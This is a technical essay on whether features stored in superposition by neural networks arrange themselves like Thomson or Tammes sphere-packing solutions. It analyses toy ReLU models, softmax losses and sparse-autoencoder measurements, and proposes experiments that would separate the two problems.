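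If active features always have strength 1, the order reverses, as it did for six features in four dimensions. Each error is then a², so the loss is 2 × 1 + 6 × 1/4 = 3.5 for the bipyramid and 4 × 1 = 4 for the pyramid.

These differences are also small compared with the rest of the loss. Averaged over the ten pairs of active features, the errors for uniform strengths are 0.0708 and 0.0667 per input. When each feature is active 5% of the time, inputs with two active features are about a tenth as common as inputs with one, so the pyramid's advantage is roughly 0.0004 for each input with one active feature. For comparison, leaving a feature out adds an average error of 1/3 whenever that feature is active.

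A bipyramid in a trained five-feature network would therefore be weak evidence that features repel each other as charges do. It could equally result from the distribution of strengths, or from a run that started near the bipyramid and had almost no gradient to move it away.

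## Training experiments with many features and 30 hidden dimensions

With three hidden dimensions, one can compare a trained arrangement with lists of known solutions. The best-known evidence for the Thomson comparison comes from larger networks, where nobody has such a list for the whole space. Researchers instead looked for small shapes inside the 30-dimensional arrangement and identified them mainly by a single number per feature.

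### The 400-feature experiment

Elhage and colleagues trained their ReLU network with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions. Within each model, all features were equally important and equally sparse, but the sparsity varied from model to model. To count the stored features, they added up the squared lengths of the columns of W, since a stored feature has a squared length near 1 and an ignored one near 0. Dividing 30 by this sum gives the number of hidden dimensions per stored feature.

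As sparsity rises, the network stores more features and this ratio falls, with plateaus near 1 and then near 1/2. On the plateau at 1/2, the features form antipodal pairs, with each pair sharing one dimension. Elhage and colleagues report that the total number of features hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the number of dimensions, and that doubling the dimensions doubles the number of stored features.

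To see what individual features do, they defined the feature dimensionality

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. The denominator measures how much all the features together use the direction of feature i. In an antipodal pair of length 1, the feature and its opposite each contribute 1, so D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. A feature perpendicular to all others has D = 1, and Elhage and colleagues assign 0 to a feature that the network doesn't learn.

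In the trained networks, D clusters at a few fractions. When p features of equal length fill d dimensions evenly, D is d/p, which gives the fractions below.

| Shape | Features p | Dimensions d | D | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.333 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.309 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 0.26 to 0.33, depending on height |

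For a few networks, Elhage and colleagues also drew a graph in which each feature is a node and the weight of the line between two features is the absolute value of their dot product. No line connects perpendicular features, so each shape appears as a separate cluster.

### What the fractions can and cannot identify

If all features have equal length, D = 1/(1 + Σκ²), where the sum is over a feature's overlaps κ with all the others. Because D uses squared overlaps, reversing a feature's direction doesn't change it, although with a ReLU, whether two features interfere depends on the sign of their overlap.

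Very different arrangements can also have the same D. For example, a plane can contain three directions that form a regular triangle and two more that are perpendicular to each other. The squared projections onto any direction in the plane add up to 3/2 from the triangle and 1 from the other two, so all five features have D = 1/(5/2) = 2/5, as in a regular pentagon. But the closest two directions are at most 45 degrees apart, compared with 72 degrees in the pentagon. A cluster at 2/5 is therefore evidence that five features share two dimensions evenly, but the graph or the weights are needed to tell whether they form a pentagon.

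### The antiprism as evidence for Thomson

Elhage and colleagues link their shapes to the Thomson problem partly because those shapes include the square antiprism. This shape is much less familiar than the cube and is known mainly as the Thomson solution for eight points.

The antiprism does count against a cube, but it doesn't favour Thomson over Tammes, since both problems have an antiprism as their solution for eight points and differ only in its height. D could in principle reveal the height. With c as the squared height of each square above or below the middle, the eight squared projections onto the vertical axis add up to 8c, and those onto any horizontal axis to 4(1 − c). A corner has a squared vertical component of c and a squared horizontal component of 1 − c, so

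1/D = 8c² + 4(1 − c)².

| Arrangement of eight features | Squared height c | D | Overlap within a square | Overlap between squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tammes antiprism | 0.261 | 0.366 | 0.261 | 0.261 |
| Lowest one-sparse loss found, fitted bias | 0.269 | 0.368 | 0.269 | 0.248 |
| Thomson antiprism | 0.314 | 0.374 | 0.314 | 0.171 |
| Antiprism with D exactly 3/8 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.138 |

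These values are calculated for equal lengths, not measured. The gap between the Tammes value and 3/8 is less than 0.009, which is under a millimetre on a plot 10 centimetres tall with an axis from 0 to 1, or about the size of a plotted dot. The published lines don't distinguish the Thomson and Tammes arrangements either, because Elhage and colleagues drew those lines at exact fractions after seeing where the points clustered. The overlaps would distinguish the arrangements, because the overlap within a square is nearly twice the overlap between squares in a Thomson antiprism, while the two are equal in a Tammes antiprism. Anyone with the trained weights could check this in a few lines of code.

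An antiprism and a cube both have D = 3/8, but their graphs differ. Each corner of a cube has one strong line, to the opposite corner, and six equal weak ones. Each corner of an antiprism has two strong lines, to the far corners of the other square.

### Split lines and perpendicular groups

The other reason is that some shapes have corners that aren't all alike. For the triangular bipyramid, which has five features in three dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found points at D = 2/3 and 1/2, rather than the line at 3/5 that might have appeared if the features shared the space equally. They explain that the bipyramid, the Thomson solution for five charges, consists of a triangle and an antipodal pair in perpendicular spaces, so the triangle's features have D = 2/3 and the pair's have 1/2. Similarly, a pentagonal bipyramid gives five features at 2/5 and two at 1/2, not seven at 3/7.

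The explanation of the fractions is right, but they are weak evidence for a link to the Thomson problem, because any network with triangles and pairs in perpendicular spaces has both lines. If ten triangles and ten pairs fill 30 dimensions, every triangle forms a bipyramid with every pair, which makes 100 bipyramids out of 50 features. Calling some of them Thomson solutions adds nothing to the statement that the groups are perpendicular.

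The ReLU loss can explain the perpendicular groups without any long-range repulsion. At zero bias, every arrangement with zero loss on inputs with one active feature splits into perpendicular groups, each with at most one more feature than it has dimensions. The plateau is consistent with this, since the largest such arrangement in 30 dimensions consists of 30 antipodal pairs. This arrangement also solves the Thomson and Tammes problems for 60 points.

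Zero one-sparse loss only partly explains these groups. It allows irregular triangles, such as one with gaps of 130, 130 and 100 degrees. The three features would then have D = 0.55, 0.69 and 0.69, so points would scatter around the line at 2/3. It also allows larger simplexes, such as five features in four dimensions, with D = 4/5. And it doesn't explain why a network with 400 available features would form triangles at all, since two pairs store four features in two dimensions without one-sparse loss, while a triangle stores only three.

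Neither sphere problem addresses this last issue, because both fix the number of points in advance. Triangles and tetrahedra must arise either because inputs have several active features or because training stops before reaching the best arrangement. There is some evidence that training passes through other arrangements. In a network whose features all ended as antipodal pairs, Elhage and colleagues saw individual features jump between values of D during training, and the loss dropped suddenly at the same moments.

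They also suggest that three-dimensional Thomson solutions appear in a 30-dimensional network because higher-dimensional solutions may often be combinations of one-, two- and three-dimensional ones. This holds for 60 points but not for every number of points. For example, Dragnev and Musin's theorem implies that, under the logarithmic energy, the best arrangement of 32 points in 30 dimensions is two perpendicular simplexes, each with 16 points in 15 dimensions. Features arranged this way would have D = 15/16.

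### Beyond two features per dimension

Pentagons and antiprisms store more than two features per dimension, so some of their features must overlap positively. The choice between soft repulsion and hard caps could therefore matter only for these two shapes on the published list. In an experiment with five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found two antipodal pairs, with one feature left out, at 80% sparsity and a pentagon at 90%, which gives a rough idea of the sparsity at which such shapes appear.

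Fifteen perpendicular pentagons hold 75 features in 30 dimensions, with a largest overlap of 0.309. The same 75 features fit into ten perpendicular three-dimensional spaces, five with seven features and five with eight. If each space has its Tammes arrangement, the largest overlap is only 0.261, so the pentagons can't be the Tammes solution for 75 points.

The one-sparse loss is also lower for the three-dimensional groups. In units where an ignored feature has a loss of 1, the pentagons have a total loss of 15 × 0.237 = 3.56. The three-dimensional groups, in the best arrangements found above, have 5 × 0.161 + 5 × 0.305 = 2.33, about 35% less. Which design has the lower Riesz energy depends on the exponent. At s = 1, the familiar Thomson energy, the pentagons have about 0.01% less energy, even when the three-dimensional groups are in their Thomson shapes. At s = 28, the Coulomb exponent for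 30 dimensions, the three-dimensional groups in their Tammes shapes have about 40% less. Pentagons in a 30-dimensional network are therefore consistent with the Thomson energy, but the margin is so small that something else probably determines the arrangement.

A more extreme construction shows that the one-sparse loss can't be what limits the number of stored features. A Steiner system, a known combinatorial design, selects 63 sets of four coordinates out of 28 so that any two sets share at most one. Each set provides four mutually perpendicular directions with entries of ±1/2, plus their opposites. Two directions from the same set are perpendicular or opposite, and two from different sets have an overlap of at most 1/4. This gives 63 × 8 = 504 directions in 28 dimensions, enough for all 400 features.

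If the bias cancels every overlap up to κ = 0.25, the loss per feature is κ²(3 + κ)/4 = 0.0625 × 3.25/4 = 0.051, or about 20 for all 400 features. A network that stores 75 features as pentagons and ignores the other 325 has a loss of about 329. If only inputs with one active feature counted, the best network would store every feature and form no pentagons.

At an activity rate of 1%, though, four of the 400 features are active on average. The variance of the interference is proportional to Σκ², which is 1 for an antipodal pair, 1.5 for a pentagon and 17 for the full set of 504 directions. So inputs with several active features strongly affect the number of stored features, and with it the typical value of D. This also fits the observation that doubling the dimensions doubles the number of stored features. At a fixed tolerance for overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially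 with dimension, as Shi and colleagues note, whereas small perpendicular groups give linear growth.

An output is affected only by features in its own group, and the groups are small. At an activity rate of 1%, an active feature in a pentagon has no other active feature in its group 96% of the time. At 5%, this falls to 81%. If all 75 features overlapped one another, the figures would be 48% and 2%. Elhage and colleagues suggest that small groups may arise because interference from many features at once is especially harmful. Once a small group exists, the one-sparse loss is a reasonable guide to its angles, even when it is useless for the network as a whole.

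### Capacity and tight frames

Later theory explains the fractions without using repulsion. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that the values of D over all features add up to nearly the number of hidden dimensions. They then prove what follows if the sum equals that number exactly.

Their main object is the matrix F = WWᵀ, which records how strongly the features together use each direction of the hidden space. In terms of F, Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴/(WᵢᵀFWᵢ). If the features span the whole space, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

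Dᵢ ≤ WᵢᵀF⁻¹Wᵢ,

and the right-hand sides add up to m, the number of hidden dimensions. The total of D therefore can't exceed m. It equals m only if every feature vector is an eigenvector of F, meaning that multiplying it by F changes its length but not its direction.

Features with different eigenvalues therefore belong to perpendicular groups, because eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are perpendicular. It also follows that, within a group, the squared projections of the features onto a unit vector in their shared space add up to the same number whichever unit vector is chosen. Mathematicians call such a set a tight frame. For p unit vectors in d dimensions, this number is p/d, so D = d/p.

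Shi and colleagues show that D is the same quantity as the "feature capacity" of Scherlis and colleagues (2022), and they credit that work with the upper bound and the tight frames in perpendicular blocks. Ivanov and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments, training 3,200 networks with 1,024 equally important features. They used 32 hidden sizes from 16 to 512, 50 sparsities from 0 to 0.99, and two random seeds for each combination.

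The total of D stayed close to m throughout. It fell slightly short at high sparsity, where some features no longer lay close to a single eigenspace. Ivanov and colleagues prove that such features can't take up much capacity when the total shortfall is small. For example, if the total is within 2% of m, features that fall at least 20% short of their individual limits account for at most 10% of the capacity.

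The fractions provide little evidence about which energy is at work, because perpendicular groups that use their space evenly have D = d/p whatever force arranged them. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that a tight frame determines the shape only for a simplex. For other groups, they compare the eigenspaces of the table of dot products with those of known symmetric patterns. This comparison identifies a shape but doesn't explain why training produced it. To explain why eight features form an antiprism and not a cube, they point to the original experiment and to the Thomson problem, though the Tammes problem would have worked equally well.

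The antiprism also shows a limit of the theorem, because it is a tight frame only at c = 1/3, and the Thomson, Tammes and lowest one-sparse-loss antiprisms all have other heights. The eight values of D would add up to 3 for a tight frame, but they add up to 2.995 for the Thomson antiprism, 2.945 for the one with the lowest loss and 2.931 for the Tammes antiprism. If biased ReLU networks form antiprisms close to the Tammes height, we would therefore expect a shortfall of about 2% at high sparsity. The observed shortfall could equally have other causes, such as the few features that spread across many eigenspaces. Measuring D within each eight-feature group would help to distinguish between these explanations.

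Ivanov and colleagues verified only in toy models that features use almost exactly the available capacity. They hypothesise but have not proved that the resulting shapes are stable under gradient descent. Their general tools apply to any weight matrix, but recovering the full geometry requires the capacity assumption.

Shi and colleagues write in their September 2026 survey that the resemblance to Thomson-type problems motivates a geometric interpretation, and that the original work treated its detailed list of shapes as tentative. In that work, Elhage and colleagues called the structure almost "too elegant to be true" and thought that at least part of it was probably specific to their toy model. Shi and colleagues add that a trained shape must be interpreted together with the loss and the data that produced it.

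### An experiment that would separate the two problems

None of the fractions on the published list distinguishes Thomson from Tammes, so a better experiment would use a number of features for which the two solutions have different shapes. The best choice is seven equal features in three dimensions. Elhage and colleagues note that one can plot the features of a three-dimensional network directly.

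The experiment would be run once with every bias fixed at zero and once with trained biases. The calculated losses give opposite predictions for the two versions.

| Seven features in three dimensions | Pentagonal bipyramid (Thomson) | Tammes arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest angle | 72° | 77.9° |
| Perpendicular pairs | 10 | 0 |
| D at equal lengths | 0.40 (five), 0.50 (two) | 0.39 (one), 0.42 (three), 0.45 (three) |
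| Total loss, zero bias | 0.802 | 0.920 |
| Total loss, fitted bias | 0.237 | 0.163 |

With trained biases, the features should settle near the Tammes arrangement but not exactly in it, because a small shift of the two rings lowers the loss to 0.161. The number of perpendicular pairs is a more robust sign than the smallest angle, because small shifts don't eliminate all ten right angles.

Ten features would be a useful second case. The smallest angles of the Thomson and Tammes solutions differ by only about one degree, so one would have to compare the full list of angles to tell them apart. At zero bias, an arrangement of two poles and a square antiprism, with the height chosen to minimize the loss, has a total loss of 3.73. Storing six features as an octahedron and ignoring the other four gives a loss of 4, so the network should gain by storing all ten.

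Eleven features are less suitable for the zero-bias version, because the Tammes arrangement has a loss of about 5.2, while an octahedron with five features left out has a loss of 5. Training might well drop features, leaving fewer than eleven points to compare. This problem should disappear with trained biases, and the smallest angles of the Thomson and Tammes solutions differ by almost five degrees.

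The first runs should use inputs with exactly one active feature, as Chen and colleagues did, so that the data match the calculation. A second set could use seven independent features, each active 1% of the time, which makes inputs with two active features only 3% as common as inputs with one. Each setting needs many random starts, and the comparison should use the run with the lowest loss, as Elhage and colleagues did for their pentagons. Some runs should also start from each of the two candidate arrangements, because a feature with a short vector and a negative bias may receive no gradient and never join the arrangement.

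If a trained-bias run ended in the bipyramid with a loss of 0.237, gradient descent would have stopped at a worse arrangement than it could have reached. That wouldn't refute the calculation, since explicit weights with a lower loss exist. If most random starts ended there, the Thomson solution would describe what training usually finds, even though it doesn't have the lowest loss. A loss clearly below 0.161 would be more surprising, because neither sphere problem would predict the shape that produced it.

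## Experiments with other data and losses, and measurements in larger models

The Thomson and Tammes problems treat all points as interchangeable, and neither rewards placing any pair close together. Features in real data break both assumptions, because some of them tend to occur together. Many networks also train on a loss other than squared error, which changes the penalty for a given overlap.

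### Features that occur together

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the ReLU network of Elhage and colleagues on twelve features that behave like the months of the year. For each input, they picked a month on a circle and added a little noise. Each feature was then 1 with a probability that fell with its distance from the resulting point, and 0 otherwise. Their default settings give about 4.3 active features per input, so the data are dense as well as correlated.

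With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the feature directions formed a circle that followed the correlations, as they did in a network without a ReLU. With six to ten dimensions, the ReLU network formed antipodal pairs instead. Six is the smallest number of dimensions that can hold twelve features as mutually perpendicular antipodal pairs. Months half a year apart also suit this pairing because they are rarely active together. By the same recipe, two such months are both active on about 0.5% of inputs, compared with 13% if they were independent.

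A short calculation shows where the attraction comes from. Take two features with squared length u and overlap κ, leave out the ReLU, and let the biases offset the averages, so that the strengths x and y are measured from their means. The error in the first output is (u − 1)x + uκy, and its average square is

(1 − u)²s − 2u(1 − u)κc + u²κ²s,

where s is the variance of each strength and c is their covariance. The last term is the usual penalty on overlap. If u is below 1 and the features tend to occur together, the middle term falls as κ rises, and the best overlap is κ = (1 − u)c/(us). With u = 0.5 and c = 0.4s, it is 0.4. A feature whose own signal is too weak can borrow the missing part from a related feature.

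No Riesz energy has a term that favours placing two features close together, because every pair's energy falls as the pair moves apart. The Tammes criterion has no such term either, since it never improves when the closest pair moves closer. Neither measure depends on which feature is assigned to which direction. In a plane, twelve evenly spaced directions solve both problems, and all 19,958,400 possible orders of the months around the circle tie, whereas the correlated data favour calendar order.

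Borrowing also needs smaller weights. Prieto and colleagues point out that filtering interference with a ReLU needs a squared length of about 1 for every feature, so the total is roughly the number of features. Projecting the data onto its m main directions of variation needs a total of only m. With 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, the projection's total is ten times smaller, so weight decay, which penalises large weights, favours it.

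They tested this on Wikipedia text, where each input records which of 10,000 common words occur in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. With 1,000 hidden dimensions, the months again formed a circle, and a linear readout explained 98% of their variance. Words with related meanings formed clusters at 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 but returned when the network was trained with weight decay. The network barely reconstructed "Beatles" when the word was active alone, but the surrounding words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained it.

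The ReLU still mattered in these networks. In an 800-dimensional network, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words to their chosen standard, but 4,073 others required a nonlinear readout. Repulsion and attraction can therefore operate in the same network, and Prieto and colleagues have no complete theory of when each dominates.

A circle doesn't prove that features are correlated, though. Prieto and colleagues also found one in a network that adds numbers modulo 113, where the inputs are uncorrelated. The network computes with sines and cosines, and plotting those two values against each other gives a circle.

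### Polygons made of training examples

The points of a polygon are not always features. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same ReLU network on a fixed number T of examples instead of an unlimited supply. The network had two hidden dimensions, and the data had 10,000 features, each active 0.1% of the time. They rescaled every input to length 1.

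When T was small, the feature directions looked disordered, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with T corners. When T was large, five features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. At intermediate values of T, the arrangements were messy and the error on new data was highest.

The Tammes criterion is exact for the polygon of examples, at least in an idealised calculation. An example has ten active features on average, and two examples share only 0.01 on average, so we can treat the examples as perpendicular inputs. Each input is then exactly one example at full strength, so there are none of the weak signals that a negative bias normally distorts. If the largest overlap between hidden vectors is κ, a relative threshold of κ and a squared length of 1/(1 − κ) give every example the right output and remove all interference.

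Any T distinct directions can therefore reach zero loss, but some require larger weights than others. If all the vectors have the same length, the squared weights add up to T/(1 − κ), which is smallest when κ is smallest. Even slight weight decay therefore favours the Tammes arrangement among these equal-length, zero-loss solutions. Each vector's squared length is then 1.45 for five examples and about 46 for thirty, which fits Henighan and colleagues' finding that the vectors grew with T up to about 30.

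These experiments can't confirm the calculation because the same polygons also solve the Thomson problem in a plane. An experiment with seven examples in three dimensions could, because the Tammes arrangement needs a total squared weight of 8.86, while the Thomson solution, a pentagonal bipyramid, needs 9.24 even if its two poles can be shorter than its other vectors.

It is less certain how large the dataset must be before networks start learning features. Henighan and colleagues saw the change at about 5,000 examples. Adam Jermyn, whose replication appears with their paper, saw it at 20,000 and couldn't find the cause of the difference. In further runs he varied the sparsity and found that the networks learned features once each had occurred roughly ten times. He also repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, and it took the place of one of the pentagon's five features.

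### Quadratic and active-only losses

Small polytopes also depend on the ReLU. Scherlis and colleagues, in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), studied a two-layer network with quadratic activations. Like Elhage and colleagues' ReLU network, it ignored some features, gave others a dimension of their own and let the rest share dimensions. But the features that shared dimensions always formed one large block, whereas in the ReLU network they formed many small ones.

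Squaring changes the pair energy. In a network that squares its hidden values and adds them up, two features with values x and y and overlap κ produce a product term proportional to κxy. If the features are independent and average zero, the mean square of that term is proportional to κ², as is the interference in the network without a ReLU. An antipodal pair, which has zero energy with a ReLU, is then the worst arrangement for two features.

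A large block also gives the network more freedom. Scherlis and colleagues note that the capacity of each block, the total number of dimensions its features occupy, must be a whole number. For example, three features in a small block have to share exactly two dimensions, even if their importance would justify slightly less. In a large block, the network can adjust each feature's share almost continuously.

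Shi and colleagues add that sharing helps in this model only if the features' kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average second power. Sparse features often have high kurtosis, but this threshold holds for the quadratic model and may not hold for a ReLU.

Interference adds even less to the loss if only the active feature's output is scored. Suppose a network without a ReLU stores a hundred features as evenly spaced directions of length 1 in a plane. When one feature is active alone, its output is exactly right. Its nearest neighbours, 3.6 degrees away, have outputs 0.998 times as large, but those errors don't count towards the loss. The active feature still has the largest output, so picking the maximum would identify it. Dozens of features fit into two dimensions because inactive outputs no longer have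 to be zero.

If other features are weakly active at the same time, they add noise to the scored output whose variance is proportional to the sum of κ² over those features. That sum is 49 for the hundred evenly spaced directions. It is also 49 if fifty features share one direction and the other fifty share a perpendicular one. So even with noise, keeping the directions distinct doesn't lower this loss.

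### Softmax and the packing limit

Classifiers and language models are usually trained with a softmax cross-entropy loss, which leads much closer to a packing problem. The softmax turns the outputs into probabilities proportional to exp(output/τ), where τ is the temperature, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies this loss with more classes than dimensions. Each class's direction vector and each input's hidden vector have length 1.

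If every input's hidden vector coincides with its class direction, the loss for one class is

log(1 + Σ exp((κ − 1)/τ)),

where the sum runs over its overlaps κ with the other classes. Each neighbour pushes with a force proportional to exp(κ/τ). Unlike the ReLU energy, this never reaches zero, but at low temperature it falls so quickly that only the closest neighbours matter.

The table compares several pair energies, calculated from their formulas and scaled so that an overlap of 0.5 counts as 1.

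| Pair energy | κ = 0.5 | κ = 0.2 | κ = 0 | κ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson, s = 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Softmax, τ = 1/30 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0000003 | almost 0 |
| ReLU, β = 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared overlap | 1 | 0.16 | 0 | 1 |

Near an overlap κ, the softmax energy with temperature τ rises as steeply as a Riesz energy with exponent s = 2(1 − κ)/τ. At κ = 0.3, s is 1.4 for τ = 1 and 42 for τ = 1/30, a temperature that Jiang and colleagues cite as used in practice. Lowering τ therefore moves the loss from something like the Thomson energy to something like Tammes packing.

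The limit at zero temperature is exactly the Tammes problem if hidden vectors and class directions must coincide. Jiang and colleagues prove that if they can move separately, the class directions instead maximise the smallest distance between any one of them and the convex hull of the rest (the smallest convex region that contains them). They call this arrangement a softmax code. The distance to the hull can be much smaller than the distance to the nearest neighbour. In a regular pentagon inscribed in the unit circle, a corner is 1.18 from its nearest neighbour but only 0.69 from the line that joins its two neighbours.

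Even so, both criteria select the same arrangements in every case settled so far. Jiang and colleagues prove this in two dimensions, and in d dimensions for up to d + 1 classes. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to 2d classes. Jiang and colleagues conjecture that the criteria always agree, but the question is open for more than 2d classes in three or more dimensions. Positive overlaps are unavoidable in those cases, which include language models, since they have many more possible tokens than dimensions.

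Alcala and colleagues also show that temperature determines which of the tied packings the softmax loss favours. For six classes in four dimensions, it favours two perpendicular triangles at high temperatures and a tetrahedron with a perpendicular antipodal pair at low temperatures. By their loss formula, the switch occurs at a temperature of about 0.5, so at a practical temperature the softmax loss favours the same packing as the steep powers of 4 − d².

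Jiang and colleagues tested their prediction on CIFAR100, a set of images in 100 classes, using an image network with only ten dimensions before its final layer. At low temperatures, the smallest distance to the convex hull approached the best value, and each class's hidden vectors clustered around its class direction. This is evidence that ordinary training can come close to a packing solution, even in the range the proofs don't cover.

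The labels mattered here too. With four classes in two dimensions, the best directions form a square, and all assignments of classes to corners are equally good. But in all five training runs, cats and dogs took neighbouring corners. When Jiang and colleagues forced them to opposite corners, test accuracy was 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the other two assignments.

### Average and largest overlaps in wide networks

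In a network with hundreds of dimensions, researchers usually measure the distribution of overlaps instead of looking for a shape. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used squared overlaps to explain why wider language models have lower loss. They trained a version of the ReLU network with up to 10,240 features of unequal frequency and used weight decay to control how many it stored. For three very different frequency distributions, when the network stored nearly all the features, the loss fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions.

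They explain the result geometrically. When many directions share m dimensions, their average squared overlap is about 1/m, so squared error gives a loss that also scales as about 1/m. They report that four families of open language models also store far more than m things and follow a similar law. According to their analysis, the ReLU and the bias don't affect this scaling. The result is therefore robust, but we can learn little about the pair energy from the 1/m law.

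Random directions follow the same law. Take 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the size of the vision example below. The average squared overlap can't be smaller than

(N − m)/(m(N − 1)) = 31,232/(768 × 31,999) = 0.00127,

and for random directions it is 1/768 = 0.00130, only about 2% higher. Arrangements with many coinciding directions can reach the minimum too, as the octahedron with two features on every corner did. A low average squared overlap shows that the directions use all dimensions evenly, and nothing about how far apart the closest ones are.

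The largest overlap is a much stricter measure. Among 32,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, it is typically about 0.21. A construction from mutually unbiased bases (sets of perpendicular axes, where any two axes from different sets meet at the same angle) fits 33,024 directions into 256 dimensions with no overlap above 1/16, or 0.0625. Random directions are therefore far from a Tammes solution, although they look almost perfect when measured by the average.

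They look almost perfect by the Thomson energy as well. For small overlaps, the energy of a pair at s = 1 is proportional to 1 + κ/2 + 3κ²/8. Random overlaps average zero, so the mean energy is only about 0.05% above that of perpendicular pairs, and no arrangement of this many points can go noticeably below that. A network whose directions nearly minimise the Thomson energy may therefore have no repulsion at all. (At the Coulomb exponent for 768 dimensions, which is 766, the closest pairs dominate and random directions do badly.)

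Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, measured the whole distribution for DINOv2, a vision network trained on unlabelled images. They mention the Tammes and Thomson problems as a reason to expect well-separated directions, but they didn't fit either problem to their data. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each hidden vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Theirs had 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions, with eight active for each image patch.

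Most overlaps between the autoencoder's directions were small, but large ones were more common than among random directions, and more common still than in a set built to keep the largest overlap low. The directions started out random, moved away from good packing during training, and were concentrated in some parts of the space. The hundred directions most important for a task such as finding object boundaries were more alike than a random hundred.

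Attraction between features that occur together could explain some of this, but apparently not much. Across pairs of directions, the correlation between overlap and joint activity was 0.28, which accounts for 8% of the variance. Fel and colleagues also found some nearly antipodal pairs with opposed meanings, such as white and black shirts. A ReLU loss would favour such a pair if its two features rarely occur together, but the pair could equally be the two ends of a single feature.

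These measurements describe the autoencoder's directions, which may differ from those DINOv2 uses. Fel and colleagues required each direction to be a weighted average of real hidden vectors, so anything those vectors have in common raises the overlaps. They also suggest that the autoencoder may place more directions where the hidden vectors vary most, because that lowers its reconstruction error. The measuring method may therefore cause some of the crowding. To show packing despite these effects, a network's directions would need a largest overlap clearly below the random value of about 0.21, but the largest overlap for DINOv2 is above that value.
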